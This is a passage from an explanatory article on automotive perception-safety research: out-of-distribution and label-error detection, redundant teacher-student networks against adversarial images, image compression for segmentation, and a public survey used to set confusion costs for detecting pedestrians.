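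Others in the Wuppertal group carried the idea further without Schlicht. *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out of Distribution Detection* (2021) applies it to kinds of objects missing from the training data. The method first makes the network more sensitive to unknown objects, and the segment model then removes many of the resulting false alarms. Rottmann and colleagues had also planned to look for mistakes in human labels. In *Automated Detection of Label Errors in Semantic Segmentation Datasets* (2023), between 47.5% and 67.5% of the flagged labels in four real data sets were wrong, which is good enough if a person checks each one.

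Gottschalk told MATH+ that the research followed the same path, from measuring uncertainty to detecting unfamiliar objects. His group has since turned to vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, and he expects them to make perception more stable. The 2018 scores come from networks that are now old, but the segment model needs only class probabilities, so developers can add it to any newer network that produces them.

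### Three networks instead of one

Detecting an error helps little if the car has nothing better to fall back on. The Braunschweig group worked on this problem for *adversarial examples*, images with small, calculated changes that make a network fail. Such images are rarer on the road than rain or dirt, but they show how badly a network can perform in the worst case.

The 2020 strategy lists running several networks side by side as a safety mechanism, but identical copies would all fail on the same image. Bär, Hüger and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Redundant Teacher-Student Frameworks for Semantic Segmentation*, therefore combine three networks that differ:

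- The *teacher* is a trained network that stays fixed.
- The *static student* also stays fixed.
- The *adaptive student* keeps changing while the system runs.

In this kind of training, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's predictions. Developers normally use it to transfer what a large network has learned to a smaller one, as Andreas Bär explains on his project page, *Adversarial Robustness of Teacher-Student Networks*. The training needs no human labels, which is presumably why the adaptive student can keep learning from new images in the car.

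An attacker calculates the changes to an image for a particular set of weights. The adaptive student's weights keep changing, so an attack calculated for the static student should work less well on it. Bär and colleagues also add a new training term, the inverse feature matching loss. Ordinary feature matching trains one network to imitate another's internal features, so the inverse version presumably makes those features differ while the outputs stay similar.

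Bär and colleagues measure robustness by dividing the mean IoU on attacked images by the mean IoU on clean ones. On Cityscapes they raised this ratio from about 35% to about 80%, and they describe the accuracy on clean images as "reasonably high". For a student with a mean IoU of 60% on clean images, this improvement would raise the mean IoU under attack from 21% to 48%. They calculated the attacks against the static student, so the result shows protection against an attacker who has that network, but is much weaker evidence of protection against one who can also study the adaptive student.

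The 2019 paper came second for the best paper award at its workshop. A year later, *Robust Semantic Segmentation by Redundant Networks with a Layer-Specific Loss Contribution* (Bär, Klingner and colleagues, 2020) added a majority vote among three networks. If two label a pixel as person and the third as road, the result is person. Under the strongest attacks, this protection raised the mean IoU from 1–2% to about 50%, while the score on clean images stayed at about 75.7%. This is a large improvement, but the attacks still reduce the score by a third, which is a serious impairment.

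The arrangement has drawbacks that these scores don't measure. Three networks need more of a car's limited computing power than one. The adaptive student also complicates an assurance case, because the network in the car is no longer the one the developers tested. An argument for its safety would have to cover every state it might reach through learning, which a benchmark of still images cannot do.

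Teacher-student methods now often serve a different purpose. *A Robust Semantic Segmentation Pipeline for the CVPR 2026 8th UG2+ Challenge* (2026), by another group, uses the teacher to train the student to handle bad weather, not as a backup in the car. The student learns from labeled clear images and unlabeled images degraded by weather. For each degraded image, the teacher labels a lightly altered copy, and the student is trained to predict the same labels on heavily altered copies. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the two networks are similar, whereas the Braunschweig design depended on keeping its networks separate.

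### When a better picture gives a worse result

Fingscheidt's group also studied image compression, a more ordinary disturbance. An automated car has many cameras, and the cables from them to the central computer have limited capacity. Löhdefink and colleagues compressed Cityscapes images to about 0.06 bits per pixel, nearly 400 times less than an uncompressed colour image, and ran a segmentation network on them.

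They compared standard formats such as JPEG2000 with a *generative adversarial network* (GAN). This consists of one network that compresses and reconstructs images and another that tries to tell the reconstructions from real photographs. Engineers usually rate compression by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR),

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{M^2}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the average squared error of the pixels and $M$ their largest possible value. JPEG2000 reached 34.03 decibels on the test images and the GAN 27.73, so the GAN's squared error was about four times as large. Yet the segmentation network did better on the GAN's images, as the first row of mean IoU scores shows:

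| Segmentation network | Original images | JPEG2000 | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on original images | 75.3% | 46.0% | 50.4% |
| Then fine-tuned on JPEG2000 images | 70.8% | 65.0% | 59.7% |
| Then fine-tuned on GAN images | 66.3% | 57.6% | 63.0% |

PSNR treats all pixel errors alike, while segmentation depends on shapes and edges. The GAN blurred traffic signs but kept many edges sharper. A developer who chose the compression by PSNR would have picked the worse option for this network.

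The advantage disappears when the network is trained on compressed images, and JPEG2000 leads by 65.0% to 63.0%. This weakens Löhdefink and colleagues' conclusion that standard formats will probably not solve the capacity problem. Their finding that compression has to be judged by its effect on perception is more robust. Even the best result on compressed images was ten points below the score on original images, and the test covered only one segmentation network design.

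Braunschweig and Volkswagen have since built this principle into the training itself. Nazir, Inti and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Semantic Segmentation Transformer for In-Car or Distributed Applications*, split a network between the car and a remote data centre. The car computes intermediate features of the image and sends those in compressed form, and the remote part turns them directly into a segmentation. The training minimises

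$$J=\alpha J^{\text{dist}}+(1-\alpha)J^{\text{rate}},$$

where $J^{\text{rate}}$ is the number of bits, $J^{\text{dist}}$ the segmentation error, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Pixel error, which was still part of the GAN's training in 2019, no longer appears at all.

The 2025 design uses a transformer, a newer type of network that relates distant parts of an image to each other but needs a lot of computation. In a version that runs entirely in the car, Nazir and colleagues increased the speed on Cityscapes from 1.4 to 16.5 images a second with about the same mean IoU. In the split version, the remote part has 0.04% as many parameters as the remote part of the previous best system. These efficiency gains don't show how the network behaves under attack or on unfamiliar roads. Four of the six authors list Volkswagen as an affiliation, but Schlicht is not among them.

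## Weighing perception errors by asking the public

The standard rule for turning a network's probabilities into a map takes the most probable class for each pixel. The rule in *MetaFusion* reports rare classes more readily, but how readily a network should report a person is not obvious. If it reports one even at very low probability, the car keeps braking for nothing, but if it does so only at very high probability, the car may hit someone. From 2019, Schlicht, Hüger and the Wuppertal group treated this as a question of ethics as well as engineering, and they tried asking the public.

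### Putting a cost on each mistake

Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*, argue that the standard rule is already an ethical choice because it treats every mistake as equally bad. Mistaking a person for the road counts the same as mistaking a building for a tree. Schlicht and Hüger were co-authors, as was Radin Dardashti, a philosopher of science at Wuppertal. Volkswagen paid for part of the Wuppertal mathematicians' work under a contract on "cost-based decision rules", so it had evidently asked for research on this subject.

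The alternative is to give each kind of mistake its own *confusion cost*. Let $c(k,y)$ be the cost of answering $k$ when the truth is $y$, and $p(y\mid x)$ the probability that the network gives to $y$. The cost-based rule picks the answer with the lowest expected cost:

$$\hat y(x)=\operatorname*{argmin}_{k}\sum_{y}c(k,y)\,p(y\mid x).$$

If every wrong answer costs 1, the expected cost of answering $k$ is $1-p(k\mid x)$, which is lowest for the most probable class. The standard rule is therefore the cost-based rule with equal costs. Chan and colleagues call this attitude of treating all errors as equal "robotistic".

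In their later survey study, Chan and colleagues illustrate the rule with an object that is street with a probability of 0.6 and a dog with a probability of 0.4. Mistaking a dog for street is assigned a cost of 2, and mistaking street for a dog a cost of 1. The expected cost of answering "street" is $0\times0.6+2\times0.4=0.8$, and that of answering "dog" is $1\times0.6+0\times0.4=0.6$. The rule selects "dog" because its expected cost is lower, although street is more probable. With these costs, it selects "dog" whenever the probability of a dog is above one third. Doubling both costs would not change the answer, since only their ratio matters.

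### An altruistic and an egoistic car

Two measures describe what a change of costs does to the detection of people: recall, here the share of a person's pixels that the network finds, and *precision*, the share of the pixels it labels as a person that really show one:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}.$$

In the IoU example, the pedestrian covers 80 pixels and the network marks 100, 60 of them correctly. Recall is therefore 60/80, or 75%, and precision is 60/100, or 60%. Lowering the network's threshold for reporting a person generally raises recall and lowers precision.

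For the 2019 paper, Chan and colleagues invented two sets of costs between 1 and 1,000. The "altruistic" set gives priority to everyone in traffic, above all to people on foot, and the "egoistic" set to the safety and comfort of the car's passenger. They applied both to the Cityscapes validation images with a version of DeepLabv3+, and obtained these results for persons in the part of the image that usually shows the road:

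| Costs | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 99.8% | 41.1% |
| Equal (standard rule) | 95.0% | 89.9% |
| Egoistic | 70.1% | 93.9% |

The network and its probabilities are the same in all three rows. With the altruistic costs, it misses almost no part of a person, but nearly 60% of the pixels it labels as a person show something else. With the egoistic costs, it misses 30% of the person pixels on the road and 45% of those on the pavement. The costs are invented, so the table doesn't show what effect realistic costs would have. It does show that the choice of costs, which most developers never consider, can determine whether the car detects a pedestrian.

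Chan and colleagues conclude that neither picking the mathematically simplest rule nor building better networks avoids the choice. They sketch three ways to make it. One is to follow a strict moral rule, which might forbid ever mistaking a human for something else. Another is to judge by consequences, comparing tables like the one above. The third is to poll people and follow the majority's intuitions. They do not favour any of these, but they later tried the poll.

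### The survey

The survey ran online from June 2019 to November 2020 and collected 5,045 answers from 520 people, about ten each. Chan and colleagues released a preprint in June 2022 and published the results in the journal *AI and Ethics* in January 2023. KI Absicherung paid for part of the work.

To keep the task manageable, the researchers merged the Cityscapes classes into six categories: drivable surfaces, non-drivable surfaces such as pavements, static objects such as buildings and trees, "info" (traffic lights and signs), humans, and "dynamic" objects (vehicles, including bicycles). Each question showed a street photograph with one object highlighted. Participants used five sliders to rate how bad it would be if the car mistook the object for each of the other categories.

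The ratings compared each mistake with confusing a car with a bus. A rating of 1 meant the mistake was no worse, 10 meant it was ten times as bad ("nearly harmless"), and the scale continued in powers of ten up to one million ("fatal"). The range had to be this wide because earlier experiments had shown that the network's answers change gradually only when the weights given to mistakes differ this much. This is probably because networks tend to assign a very high probability to one answer. If a network gives road 99.9% and person 0.1%, missing a person must be weighted about a thousand times as heavily as a false alarm before the answer changes.

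The software randomly assigned each participant to answer either as a passenger in the self-driving car or as someone outside it. The two groups differed most on the worst mistake, taking a human for a drivable surface. The outsiders' average cost was $10^{5.51}$, or about 324,000, and the passengers' was $10^{4.74}$, or about 55,000. Women and men were even further apart, at about 447,000 and 40,000. Each figure is ten raised to the average exponent, so a single answer of one million does not dominate it.

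Chan and colleagues tested whether such differences could be due to chance. They divided the variance between two groups by the variance within them, then shuffled the group labels a million times and recalculated the ratio each time. The shuffled data gave a larger ratio than the real data 0.52% of the time for the two perspectives and never for women and men.

These results are probably less certain than they look. The test appears to shuffle individual answers instead of people, and one person's ten answers are likely to resemble each other. The test would then overstate the amount of independent data and understate how easily chance could produce the differences. Participants were assigned at random to answer as a passenger or not, so a real difference between those groups would come from the perspective. Gender was not assigned, so a difference between men and women could come from something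 else, such as what the participants had studied.

All groups were much closer to each other than to the standard rule of equal costs. By the measure Chan and colleagues use, the participants as a whole differed from that rule by 14.4, while the two perspectives differed from each other by 4.0 and the genders by slightly less. The researchers take this as a reason not to give up on human input just because people disagree.

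### What the costs changed on the road

Chan and colleagues then used each group's average costs in the decision rule of a newer DeepLabv3+ network. They counted how many people the network overlooked within the car's braking distance, which they set at 46.5 metres for 50 km/h and 20.6 metres for 30 km/h. A person counted as overlooked if the network labelled half or fewer of their pixels as human.

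| Costs | Overlooked within 46.5 m | Overlooked within 20.6 m | Recall for humans | Precision for humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 534 | 77 | 94.6% | 85.0% |
| Men | 550 | 79 | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| Women | 599 | 81 | 94.0% | 86.0% |
| Outsiders | 607 | 82 | 93.7% | 86.2% |
| Equal (standard rule) | 745 | 90 | 91.8% | 88.2% |

With the passengers' costs, the network overlooks 211 fewer people (28%) at the longer distance than with the standard rule, but only 13 fewer at the shorter distance, where a miss is most dangerous. Precision for humans drops by about three percentage points, and mean IoU over all categories drops from 90.0% to 82.3%.

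Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. The article gives the total number of people within 46.5 metres as 2,394 and lists 534 of them as 13.5%, but 534 is 22.3% of 2,394. Its percentages for this distance imply a total of about 3,950, so either the total or the percentages are wrong. The 2022 preprint has the same error. The article's text also gives the outsiders the best mean IoU of any group, 82.3%, but the results table lists that figure for the passengers. Neither mistake affects the comparison between the counts.

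It is harder to tell how much safer a car would be. Chan and colleagues note that the main visible change is a slight enlargement of the regions labelled as human. A person whose pixels were 45% correct may now reach 55% and count as detected, although a car would perhaps have reacted to the smaller region too. Part of the lost precision may likewise be only a wider margin around real people. The test also used a single camera network on still images, without the radar, lidar and planning software that could make up for its mistakes.

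### Why higher costs did not protect more people

Outsiders and women rated overlooking a human as more serious than passengers and men did, yet the network overlooked more people when it used the costs from outsiders and women. According to Chan and colleagues, this happens because only relative costs matter. Outsiders and women gave higher ratings to most mistakes involving humans, including false alarms. A high cost for missing a person makes the network more likely to answer "human", while a high cost for a false alarm makes it less likely to do so.

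Their published cost tables make it possible to be more specific. Suppose a pixel must show either a human or a vehicle. The rule answers "human" if the probability of a human exceeds the cost of the false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs. For the four groups, this gives:

| Costs | Human taken for a vehicle | Vehicle taken for a human | Probability needed for "human" |
|---|---|---|---|
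| Passengers | 1,510 | 1,510 | 50% |
| Men | 1,480 | 1,740 | 54% |
| Women | 1,660 | 2,750 | 62% |
| Outsiders | 1,380 | 3,160 | 70% |

The order is the same as in the counts of overlooked people. This choice is also likely to come up often, since Chan and colleagues found in 2019 that the network mainly missed partly hidden people, for example those behind cars. The matching order fits well with vehicles having caused the difference, but does not prove it. Under all four groups' costs, a probability of only 26% to 30% is enough to choose "human" over a static object, compared with 50% under the standard rule, which probably explains much of the overall improvement.

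The result is stranger for the choice between a human and the road, where the groups' ratings differed most. If a pixel is 50% human and 50% road, the outsiders' ratings give an expected cost of about 162,000 for "drivable", 5,400 for "human" and only 3,000 for "info". The rule therefore selects "info", meaning a traffic light or sign, even though the network gave that class a probability of zero. This happens because the outsiders rated mistaking the road for a sign as fairly harmless, and mistaking a person for a sign as much less serious than mistaking a person for the road. No participant can have wanted this result, which arises because they rated each confusion separately, without seeing the combined effect of their ratings.

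### Objections to asking the public

The most practical objection is that participants may not have understood what they were doing. The 412 who rated the survey's difficulty gave it an average of 3.04 out of 5, where 3 meant "challenging". Some wrote that they would have preferred school grades to factors of up to a million, and one got a feeling for the ratings only during the survey. Chan and colleagues, who include two education researchers from Bochum, suspect that some people were so busy with the sliders that they fell back on rough guesses. The outsiders had the added difficulty of imagining themselves on the street, because they saw the same photographs, taken from the car's point of view.

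Chan and colleagues reply that they kept the awkward scale on purpose, because the standard rule hides its costs and they wanted participants to see the numbers the network would use. For future surveys they suggest simpler controls, driving simulators, and pictures showing which people the car would overlook with a given set of costs. The pictures seem the most important, because they would have shown the outsiders that their high ratings were partly cancelling each other out.

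The participants were also not representative of the public. They volunteered, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most people. Of the 509 who gave their age, 394 were 24 or younger and only 15 were over 39. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the self-selection and the limited region, and they cite research showing that older people trust automated driving less. A survey of mostly young adults can show that people reject equal costs, as one would expect, but it cannot determine which costs to use in a car that shares the road with everyone.

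Even a survey with a perfect sample would only show what people think, and the majority may be wrong. The best-known such survey, the *Moral Machine* experiment, collected 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should kill in an unavoidable accident. Its critics object that some of its choices, such as one between athletes and overweight people, should never be decided by vote. Chan and colleagues agree that following majority intuitions can lead to discrimination against minorities, and add that organised groups could manipulate a survey. They see surveys as one contribution to a wider public debate, which a European Commission expert group called for in 2020.

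The *Moral Machine* is a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. Many philosophers consider the problem irrelevant to self-driving cars because such situations almost never occur. Chan and colleagues answer that confusion costs are different, because a network cannot classify a pixel without some decision rule, so the choice arises for every pixel of every image.

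Chan and colleagues find it harder to answer the objection that the trolley problem's outcomes are certain, while real decisions involve probabilities and the legal duties of manufacturers. People reason badly about probabilities, as the outsiders' ratings illustrate. Chan and colleagues concede that this may limit the value of any survey on confusion costs.

Law and ethics also limit what the costs may express. In 2017 an ethics commission of the German transport ministry ruled out offsetting victims against one another, but allowed general programming that reduces the number of injuries. Chan and colleagues therefore distinguish between choosing the costs in general and judging who would come to harm in a particular accident. The commission's rules allow costs that lower the risk for everyone, but not costs based on whose life is worth more. Its demand for "as little risk as possible" gives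 less guidance, because even a car that nobody would use because it brakes at every shadow would meet it.

Chan and colleagues neither recommend the survey's costs nor advise against using them.

### The view from industry

A section of the article also discusses public participation from the car industry's point of view. It is the closest thing to a public statement by Schlicht on ethics and law, but the article does not state who wrote which part. The abstract credits the comments to "industry leaders in the field of AI safety". Schlicht, then at CARIAD, and Hüger, at Volkswagen, are the only two of the ten authors from companies, so they very probably wrote the section. It does not distinguish Schlicht's views from Hüger's.

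Its argument starts from two safety goals. A driver assistance system should have a *positive risk balance*, so that people are safer with it than without it, and it must avoid unreasonable risk. Under ISO 26262, what counts as unreasonable depends on the situation and on the moral ideas that society accepts. Engineers who want to meet the standard therefore need to know what society expects of the car, including how well it should perceive its surroundings. A survey is one democratic way to find out, and it may also help the public accept and trust automated driving.

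This is a good argument for taking public expectations seriously, and it gives companies a reason to do so beyond goodwill. It is a weaker argument for this kind of survey, because people can have clear expectations about how often a car may miss a pedestrian without being able to express them as confusion costs. Researchers could serve the same purpose by asking people which outcomes are acceptable and letting engineers set the costs, which would avoid the errors that the sliders produced.

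According to the section, technical standards and the EU's AI Act, which was still in preparation, have an important role. Standards should draw on the work of ethics experts and on public expectations. In the preprint, standards could be instructions that engineers "should follow", which was changed to "could follow" in the published article. The new wording is less binding, though the change may only be stylistic.

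The industrial authors are more positive about the results than the rest of the article is. They call the survey approach a possible candidate for the design of automated driving systems, because it detects clearly more pedestrians in critical areas while the rate of false positives stays almost the same. The rate does stay almost the same as a share of all pixels that do not show a human, most of which are easy to classify. But the number of pixels that the network wrongly labels as human rises from about 1.76 million to 2.38 million when it uses the passengers' costs, an increase of more than a third. Whether this matters depends on how many of these pixels would make a car brake, which the study did not measure.

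They also set three conditions for using the approach in industry. Developers must judge perception together with the rest of the car, because safety concerns the whole system and other parts, such as a trajectory planner, can compensate for some perception mistakes. The survey questions must be clear enough that the answers are not misleading. Developers should also consider using what people themselves see in a traffic scene as the standard of comparison, instead of what they expect a machine to see. This would fit the idea of a positive risk balance better than ratings of confusions do, and participants would only have to look at a street and report what is there.
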